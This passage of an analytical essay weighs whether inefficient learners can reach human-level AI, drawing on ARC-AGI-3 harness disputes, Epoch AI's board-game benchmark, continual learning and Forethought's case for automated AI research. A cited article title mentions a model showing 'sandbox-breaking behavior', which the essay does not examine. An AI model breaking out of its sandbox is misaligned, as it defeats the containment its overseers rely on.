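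Another commenter there thinks the missing breakthrough could come at any time or not for a long while. Once it comes, he thinks companies could scale it up within a year, as they did with reinforcement learning on checkable answers during 2025. Without it, he expects continued scaling to produce a limited kind of human-level AI that is slow to learn deep new skills.

Most AI researchers who have answered the question seem to doubt that scaling is enough. In a survey for a 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76 per cent of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. But the question didn't cover what was missing or how long it would take to find. A researcher who expected a new training objective to succeed within two years could have given the same answer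 as one who expected nothing to work this century.

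## Can an AI reach human level while learning inefficiently?

Developers who never find the missing idea can still pay for extra data and compute. Training is expensive, but a company pays for it once and can then run millions of copies of the model. Dwarkesh Patel's June 2026 essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* describes optimists who accept that models are about a millionth as sample-efficient as people in training, but argue that the cost is spread over billions of user sessions. If a training run costs $10 billion and the model handles ten billion sessions, training adds a dollar to the cost of each.

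In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel imagines a person with a learning disability who must read all the public code on GitHub to become a competent programmer. Nobody would pay to train this person, who would be close to retirement before getting far and could only work on one project at a time. A model that learns just as inefficiently can process the same code in months and then work on any number of projects at once.

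### When sharing the cost works

Suppose, using invented round numbers, that teaching a model one office skill takes 300 experts working for a year. At 2,000 hours each and $100 an hour, they cost $60 million, and computing brings the total to $100 million. Teaching one person the same skill costs $50,000 in lost work and colleagues' time. Teaching the model is cheaper if more than 2,000 people would otherwise have to learn the skill.

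| Illustrative task | People who need the skill | Cost of training the model, per person | Cost of training a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common: standard bookkeeping | 1,000,000 | $100 | $50,000 |
| Rare: an unusual legal speciality | 200 | $500,000 | $50,000 |
| Local: how one company's departments work together | 20 | $5 million | $50,000 |
| Fast-changing: rules that change every year | 10,000 | $10,000 a year | $4,000 a year |

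The last row assumes that the model must be fully retrained each year, while a person needs a one-week course. The calculation leaves out the cost of running the model; including it would raise the break-even point. For the local task, the model breaks even only if its training costs less than $1 million, a hundredth of the assumed price, so a developer would need a much more sample-efficient method.

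Money doesn't always help with rare tasks either. If a model needs 10,000 examples of a kind of dispute that arises 50 times a year, collecting them takes 200 years whatever the budget.

How far cost sharing can go therefore depends on how much work resembles the first row. The revenue of AI companies suggests that common tasks are worth a great deal. But Patel argued in *Why I'm moderately bearish in the short term* (December 2025) that every job involves a hundred things a day that need judgment and knowledge learned on the job, and that these vary by person and by day. He concluded that nobody can automate even one job by training a model on a fixed set of skills. He has also said he would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in mid-2026.

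### Learning within a session

Optimists reply to Patel that a model doesn't need to have seen a task in training if it can learn the task when given it. On this view, we should compare a person with the trained model as it learns in context during a session, and training is closer to manufacturing the learner. New employees often take six months or more to become useful, so a model that could keep six months of work in its context might learn a job the way they do.

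This argument seems right about performance. A customer doesn't care how many tokens a model needed in training if it can learn the customer's business this week. But the argument makes the case for human-level AI depend on how well models learn in context, which researchers can test.

*Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bazigaran and Sohn, 2025) compared OpenAI's o1-mini with people on the number game, in which a player sees a few numbers between 1 and 100 that share a hidden property and judges which other numbers have it. The researchers gave o1-mini 255 sets of one to four examples, asked about every number from 1 to 100, and compared its answers with existing data from people. When shown one number, such as 10, people thought nearby numbers and multiples of 5 or 10 might also have the property, while o1-mini mostly accepted only the number it had seen. With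 four examples, o1-mini's answers were about as close as people's to those of a standard statistical model of good inference.

o1-mini probably picks whichever property makes the example most likely. A random example has a 1 in 50 chance of being 10 if the hidden property is "even", a 1 in 10 chance if it is "multiple of 10", and is certain to be 10 if it is "equal to 10". A learner using this strategy always chooses the last property, so it never generalises from a single number. Of the strategies that Bazigaran and Sohn compared, this one matched o1-mini best and people worst. People also consider how plausible each property was beforehand, and they allow for several properties instead of settling on one.

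The result is real but limited. "Only 10" is not a wrong answer, since one number isn't enough to settle the matter, and the study measured how closely the model resembled people more than how well it did. The model also dates from September 2024, and the other models tested, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, were of a similar age and did worse.

### ARC-AGI-3

The third version of the ARC-AGI puzzles, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, tests learning in context on a larger scale. A player gets an unfamiliar game with no instructions and must work out the controls, the rules and the goal by playing. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people with no preparation solved all 135 games.

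The ARC-AGI-3 score rewards learning from few actions. For each level, the number of actions a person took is divided by the number the model took, and the result is squared, with a maximum of 1. A model that takes 100 actions where a person took 10 gets 1 per cent for the level, and one that takes twice as many actions as the person on every level scores 25 per cent overall. Squaring makes weak models look worse, but it doesn't explain the launch results, because a model that finished every level at five times the human number, where ARC Prize planned to stop models, would still score 4 per cent. The best verified model in March scored 0.51 per cent, according to Zeng, Wang and colleagues in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Two months later, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5.

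| Model | Date of score (2026) | Standard harness | Provider's own memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch | March | 0.5% | Not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | See below |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | Not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | Not reported |

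The December figures are less reliable than the others because they come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), an article on a small technology site.

The two columns reflect a dispute about harnesses, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. In July, ARC Prize's standard harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action. OpenAI complained about this in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) and ran Sol again with two settings enabled, one that kept earlier reasoning and another that summarised old material instead of cutting it off.

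The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports the result as a rise from 7.8 to 38.3 per cent, which is fivefold, but OpenAI claims only a tripling in its title. Zeng and colleagues give Sol 13.3 per cent on the public games. The 38.3 per cent is about three times that, so it is probably also a score on the public games. The 7.8 per cent was Sol's score on games that ARC Prize keeps partly secret.

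In reply, François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, sensibly ruled out harnesses that were built for the test or contained knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings that any customer can use. The distinction matters because a hand-built harness can hide a model's failure to learn. In a test with Duke University, Opus 4.6 with such a harness scored 97.1 per cent on a familiar game and zero on an unfamiliar one.

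ARC Prize now reports scores from the standard harness, where a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write, and scores with a provider's own features, which also preserve the model's hidden reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 per cent with those features and no extra reasoning, compared with 62.7 per cent in the standard harness with maximum reasoning. The simplest reading is that Astra could work out the rules in both settings but often failed to write down what it would need later. Someone learning a job has to work out how things are done and also keep track of what they will need later.

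ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also compares Astra with about 500 members of the public. With OpenAI's memory features, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to remain a difference between people and machines. The median is an easier target than the one used at launch, the second-best of ten first-time players, but the result is still strong evidence that a model that learned inefficiently in training can learn efficiently in a session. However, Astra's best run cost $19,000, which is about $140 a game even if spread over all 135 games, while people received at most about $18.

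There are two reasons for caution. The games have fixed rules and clear goals, and ARC Prize says it isn't claiming that Astra has general intelligence. Developers may also have trained their models on similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public. Opus 5 improved much less on Witness, a private collection of puzzle games. It stated the hidden rules of one game before its first move because the mechanics were common, but it did worse than its predecessor when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. If practice on similar games explains much of the progress, then the quick learning came from earlier training and applies to one family of tasks.

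### Board games and video games

A better test of learning on the job would measure whether a model improves with practice. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* does this with an obscure card-based board game. A model plays ten games and can keep notes. Its score is the number of objectives, out of 21, that it completes in the better of its last two games. An experienced person needs two to four hours for each game.

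When the test began in July 2026, models scored about the same no matter how many times they had played. Epoch AI then paid 15 people to learn the game under similar conditions, and two dropped out. The best person reached all 21 objectives. Since the release of GPT-6 Astra, leading models have scored higher on average than the median person and have occasionally matched the best person.

A model could still score high by playing well from the start rather than improving with practice, so Epoch AI also tested models on only two games, without the eight practice games. In July, practice made no difference or lowered scores. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from practice in one setting, and other leading models gained two or three. The models were learning from experience, but the gains seem to level off, since extending the practice to 18 games added little.

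Two features of the test affect how much we can infer from it. Astra's first big score depended on a card that lets a player skip much of the strategy, a trick the best human had also found. Epoch AI has since banned the card. In an outside audit, Generality Labs judged that the set-up probably understates what models can learn, partly because of how it handles their memory.

Video games look harder. Julian Togelius of New York University and his colleagues write that a language model will almost certainly fail at a game it hasn't seen, according to Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games*. That claim was too strong by late 2026, at least for turn-based games. Togelius and his colleagues propose a much more demanding test, in which one system learns each of the 100 most popular games on Steam or Apple's App Store in about the time a person would need, without having trained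 on any of them. These games involve quick reactions, three-dimensional worlds and goals that may be unstated. They say nobody is close to passing this test or even seriously trying.

### What inefficient learners already do

Results outside games suggest that a system can do difficult work even if its training was inefficient. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in the mathematics of networks. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics. One was a calculation about black holes in very small universes, which physicists had abandoned in 2003 because it was too laborious. Anthropic says the model finished it largely on its own. We'd expect a learner with enormous practice to be good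 at long calculations that use a known technique, so this result is weaker evidence of originality than it sounds.

Mythos 5.2, the same model with fewer restrictions, found 89.6 per cent of 1,829 known software security flaws, though some of those flaws may have been in its training data. Mozilla's experience is more convincing, because the company had already used earlier models to remove bugs from the Firefox browser and Mythos 5.2 still roughly doubled its predecessor's results.

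Models can also build on what they know in unfamiliar settings. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick describes asking Fable 5.2 to turn a USB keyboard into a game console. He could find no public instructions for this. The model read the code of the apps that control the keyboard, worked out how to set the lights and read the knob, and wrote six working games from a single prompt.

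Robotics is a more surprising case, since Patel had used it as an example of a field where millions of hours of demonstrations weren't enough. In an announcement quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Anthropic claims that Fable 5.2 can control robots on tasks it was never explicitly trained for. In a test with a simulated two-armed robot, it beat most systems built for robotics. If independent tests confirm this, broad training can replace some of the data that a specialised system would need.

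Mollick calls the result "jagged AGI" because the model matches experts at many computer tasks but falls well short at others. This description fits what Epoch AI found when it tried leading models on its own work: none met the standard for employees.

### Skills that are hard to rehearse

Patel thinks the gaps follow a pattern. Reinforcement learning needs tasks with checkable answers, and he adds that the tasks must also be "grindable", meaning that a developer can run the same task thousands of times in parallel from the same starting point. Coding tasks are ideal because each attempt gets an identical copy of the software.

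His evidence is computer use, such as ordering an item online or filing a tax return. Checking whether an order went through is easy, yet in June 2026 Patel found progress much slower than in coding or mathematics. A developer can't send a thousand agents through the same Amazon checkout, because Amazon would detect and block them. Agents can practice on copies of websites instead, but people have to build those copies. Patel gives other possible causes, including a lack of good visual training data and the amount of context that video takes up. He expects rapid progress once models can build accurate copies themselves, so this weakness may not last long.

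Other skills can't be learned by repeating the same situation many times. Nobody can rerun an election a thousand times to find out which speech won it, or restart a company from the same day with a different first hire. Results take months or years, and the world has changed by the next attempt. For example, Mollick's article describes how he asked Fable 5.2 to start a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year. In one session, it screened 22 ideas, read the public agendas of 201 local governments and produced a newsletter about upcoming building projects, but only customers can show whether the plan was good.

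Developers are betting that practice on millions of rehearsable tasks will give models a general ability to plan and learn, which will then carry over to business or politics. Patel doubts that it will carry over that far. He cites a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a model trained on short contexts may do worse on long ones. If training on short tasks doesn't fully prepare a model for longer versions of them, it is unlikely to prepare one to run a company. The remark is weak evidence, as Patel partly admits. Astra's results, which came three months after his essay, suggest that transfer to new closed games is better than he feared, but they don't cover his main examples.

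### Learning that lasts

Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that current language models, unlike people, don't retain what they learn on the job. Developers adjust a model's parameters in large batches before release, and telling the deployed model that it did well doesn't change them. In people, the hippocampus stores new memories quickly and keeps them fairly separate, while the cortex changes slowly. Models have no fast memory system that passes what it stores to a slower one. Many researchers consider this inability to keep learning a major obstacle to general-purpose AI, and some consider it the biggest.

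A very long context could substitute for storing what a model learns in its parameters, but it takes up a lot of memory. Patel gives the example of the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, which stores about 320 kilobytes for every token in its context. Training stores only about 0.075 bits per token in the parameters, 35 million times less. He also estimates that an hour of video takes about a million tokens. Six months of full-time work is around 1,000 hours, so a video of it would need a billion tokens and 320 terabytes, over 2,000 times the size of the model. Newer designs compress the context, and a model could keep text instead of video, but a system that never moves anything into its parameters still has to keep a growing record for every job it does.

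Moving the lessons into the parameters brings back the original problem, because ordinary training needs so many examples. Cursor, which makes programming tools, does keep training one deployed model, but that model makes over 400 million predictions a day, all about which edits a programmer will accept. One employee's week at one company provides far less data.

Patel describes two possible solutions. In on-policy self-distillation, a model attempts a task from a past session with no memory of that session, and training moves its predictions towards those it makes with the whole session in its context. This method doesn't need a checkable answer and gives feedback on every token, but it can preserve only what the model learned during the session. His more speculative idea is "dreaming", in which a model builds simulations of its work and practises in them. He thinks that by the end of 2027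 models might be able to work with someone for a week and retain what they learned.

He rejects written notes as an alternative, comparing them to teaching the saxophone by having each beginner try it once and leave notes for the next beginner. Epoch AI's board game suggests that he goes too far, since the best models improved between games and notes were the main thing that carried over. But the notes helped only up to a point, and playing a board game depends more than playing the saxophone on facts and plans that one can write down.

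### AI research as the hard case

Patel says the companies plan to handle jobs that need constant learning by first automating AI research, then letting the automated researchers solve sample efficiency. An inefficient learner would then have to reach human level at only one job, AI research. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) defends a version of this plan. It argues that AI research could speed up sharply inside a data centre as AI improves AI software, and that a shortage of data would slow this process but not stop it.

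Forethought expects AI to match human researchers first through numbers, speed and knowledge, while remaining a weaker learner. AI might therefore match people at the techniques it inherited and then fall behind them again at the ones it invents, a problem Forethought calls the paradigm tax. Today's models can work with the transformer because they trained on millions of articles, tutorials and programs that use it. When AI invents a replacement, none of that material will exist for the new method, and a few AI-written papers won't be enough, because an inefficient learner needs to see an idea in many different contexts. Developers can compensate by generating large amounts of practice material or by improving in-context learning, but both take time and compute.

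Improving data also gets harder above human level. Companies can currently hire experts or build tasks from existing software. A system better than any expert would have to produce better examples from scratch, for instance by thinking longer than usual about each one. Forethought would be surprised if all these difficulties more than doubled the length of the speed-up.

It argues that progress would keep accelerating because the tax is about the same at every step. Suppose that successive advances would otherwise take 10, 8 and 6.4 months. If the tax makes each one take 50 per cent longer, they take 15, 12 and 9.6 months, and progress still accelerates. But if the tax grows, so that they take 1.5, about 1.9 and about 2.3 times as long, each advance takes 15 months and progress stops accelerating. The tax could well grow, because every new technique would build on earlier ones that people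 never wrote about either. It could also vanish if an early invention were a sample-efficient learning method. Forethought gives reasons to expect the tax to end eventually, but doesn't measure how large it is or whether it would grow or shrink.

Forethought also concedes that some improvements in algorithms work only with growing amounts of compute, and that compute would grow slowly during a rapid speed-up in software. If progress were half as fast without growth in compute, there might be no acceleration at all. This problem may matter more than the tax. Forethought classes it as a shortage of compute, not data, which is fair, but Gundlach and colleagues' experiments suggest that most past gains depended on growing compute.

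If AI found an efficient learning method, Forethought thinks it would soon learn most other jobs. A trained network does badly outside its field, but learning methods tend to work across fields. The program that mastered chess could also learn Go, and the transformer, designed for text, works for images and robots. If 1,000 people in each occupation recorded their work for four months, each occupation would have over 300 years of recorded experience. For work specific to one role, AI could shadow the person who does it. Companies might refuse to share such records, but Forethought expects competition and exclusive contracts to overcome most of this resistance. It guesses that AI would learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year.

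Patel's examples show a gap in the recordings. Watching a thousand people for four months supplies plenty of experience, but none of the recordings would cover a five-year project from start to finish. An efficient learner might need to see only a few such projects, but it would still have to wait for them to finish or rely on old records.

### Can a weak learner find a better way to learn?

The plan assumes that systems with poor sample efficiency can discover a method with good sample efficiency. This is possible in principle, since evolution produced such a method without aiming for one. Forethought points out that companies, unlike evolution, can aim at the goal and measure their progress. But evolution had an enormous number of trials, so its success doesn't show that a shorter search would work.

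A stronger argument is that sample efficiency is unusually easy to practise improving. A researcher can fix a small collection of text, train a model on it and check the result by measuring the loss, then repeat this many times. That makes the task much more like coding than like running for office. Baron and colleagues' experiments with 100 million tokens used about 10¹⁹ FLOP for a typical good result. A chip that does 10¹⁵ FLOP per second could finish that in under three hours at top speed, so a thousand chips could test over 8,000 ideas a day.

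A small test can select the wrong method. The ranking of architectures can change with scale, and the small networks that did well on the ARC puzzles were useless for anything else. Forethought proposes developing methods on some digital tasks and checking them on very different ones. That should expose methods that work only on narrow tasks, but it will miss a weakness that appears only in a training run too expensive to repeat.

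Choosing which ideas deserve a large run takes judgment, and the evidence that AI has it is mixed. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, reports a METR estimate that AI is speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly 3. That is a large effect for systems that learn so inefficiently, but people still work alongside them, and AI may speed up work in a known paradigm without being able to find a new one. The same article quotes Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.2 in biology, in which experts found it very good at reviewing literature and at computation but poor at judging which ideas were new and which details mattered. If this weakness extends to machine learning, an automated laboratory could run thousands of experiments and overlook the important one.

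Forethought accepts that a lack of data on research taste might significantly delay the automation of AI research, so its argument about what happens after that automation provides no date for human-level AI. ARC-AGI-4 may provide more direct evidence. According to Faisal, ARC Prize plans to release it in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require a solver to create new ideas instead of applying known ones.
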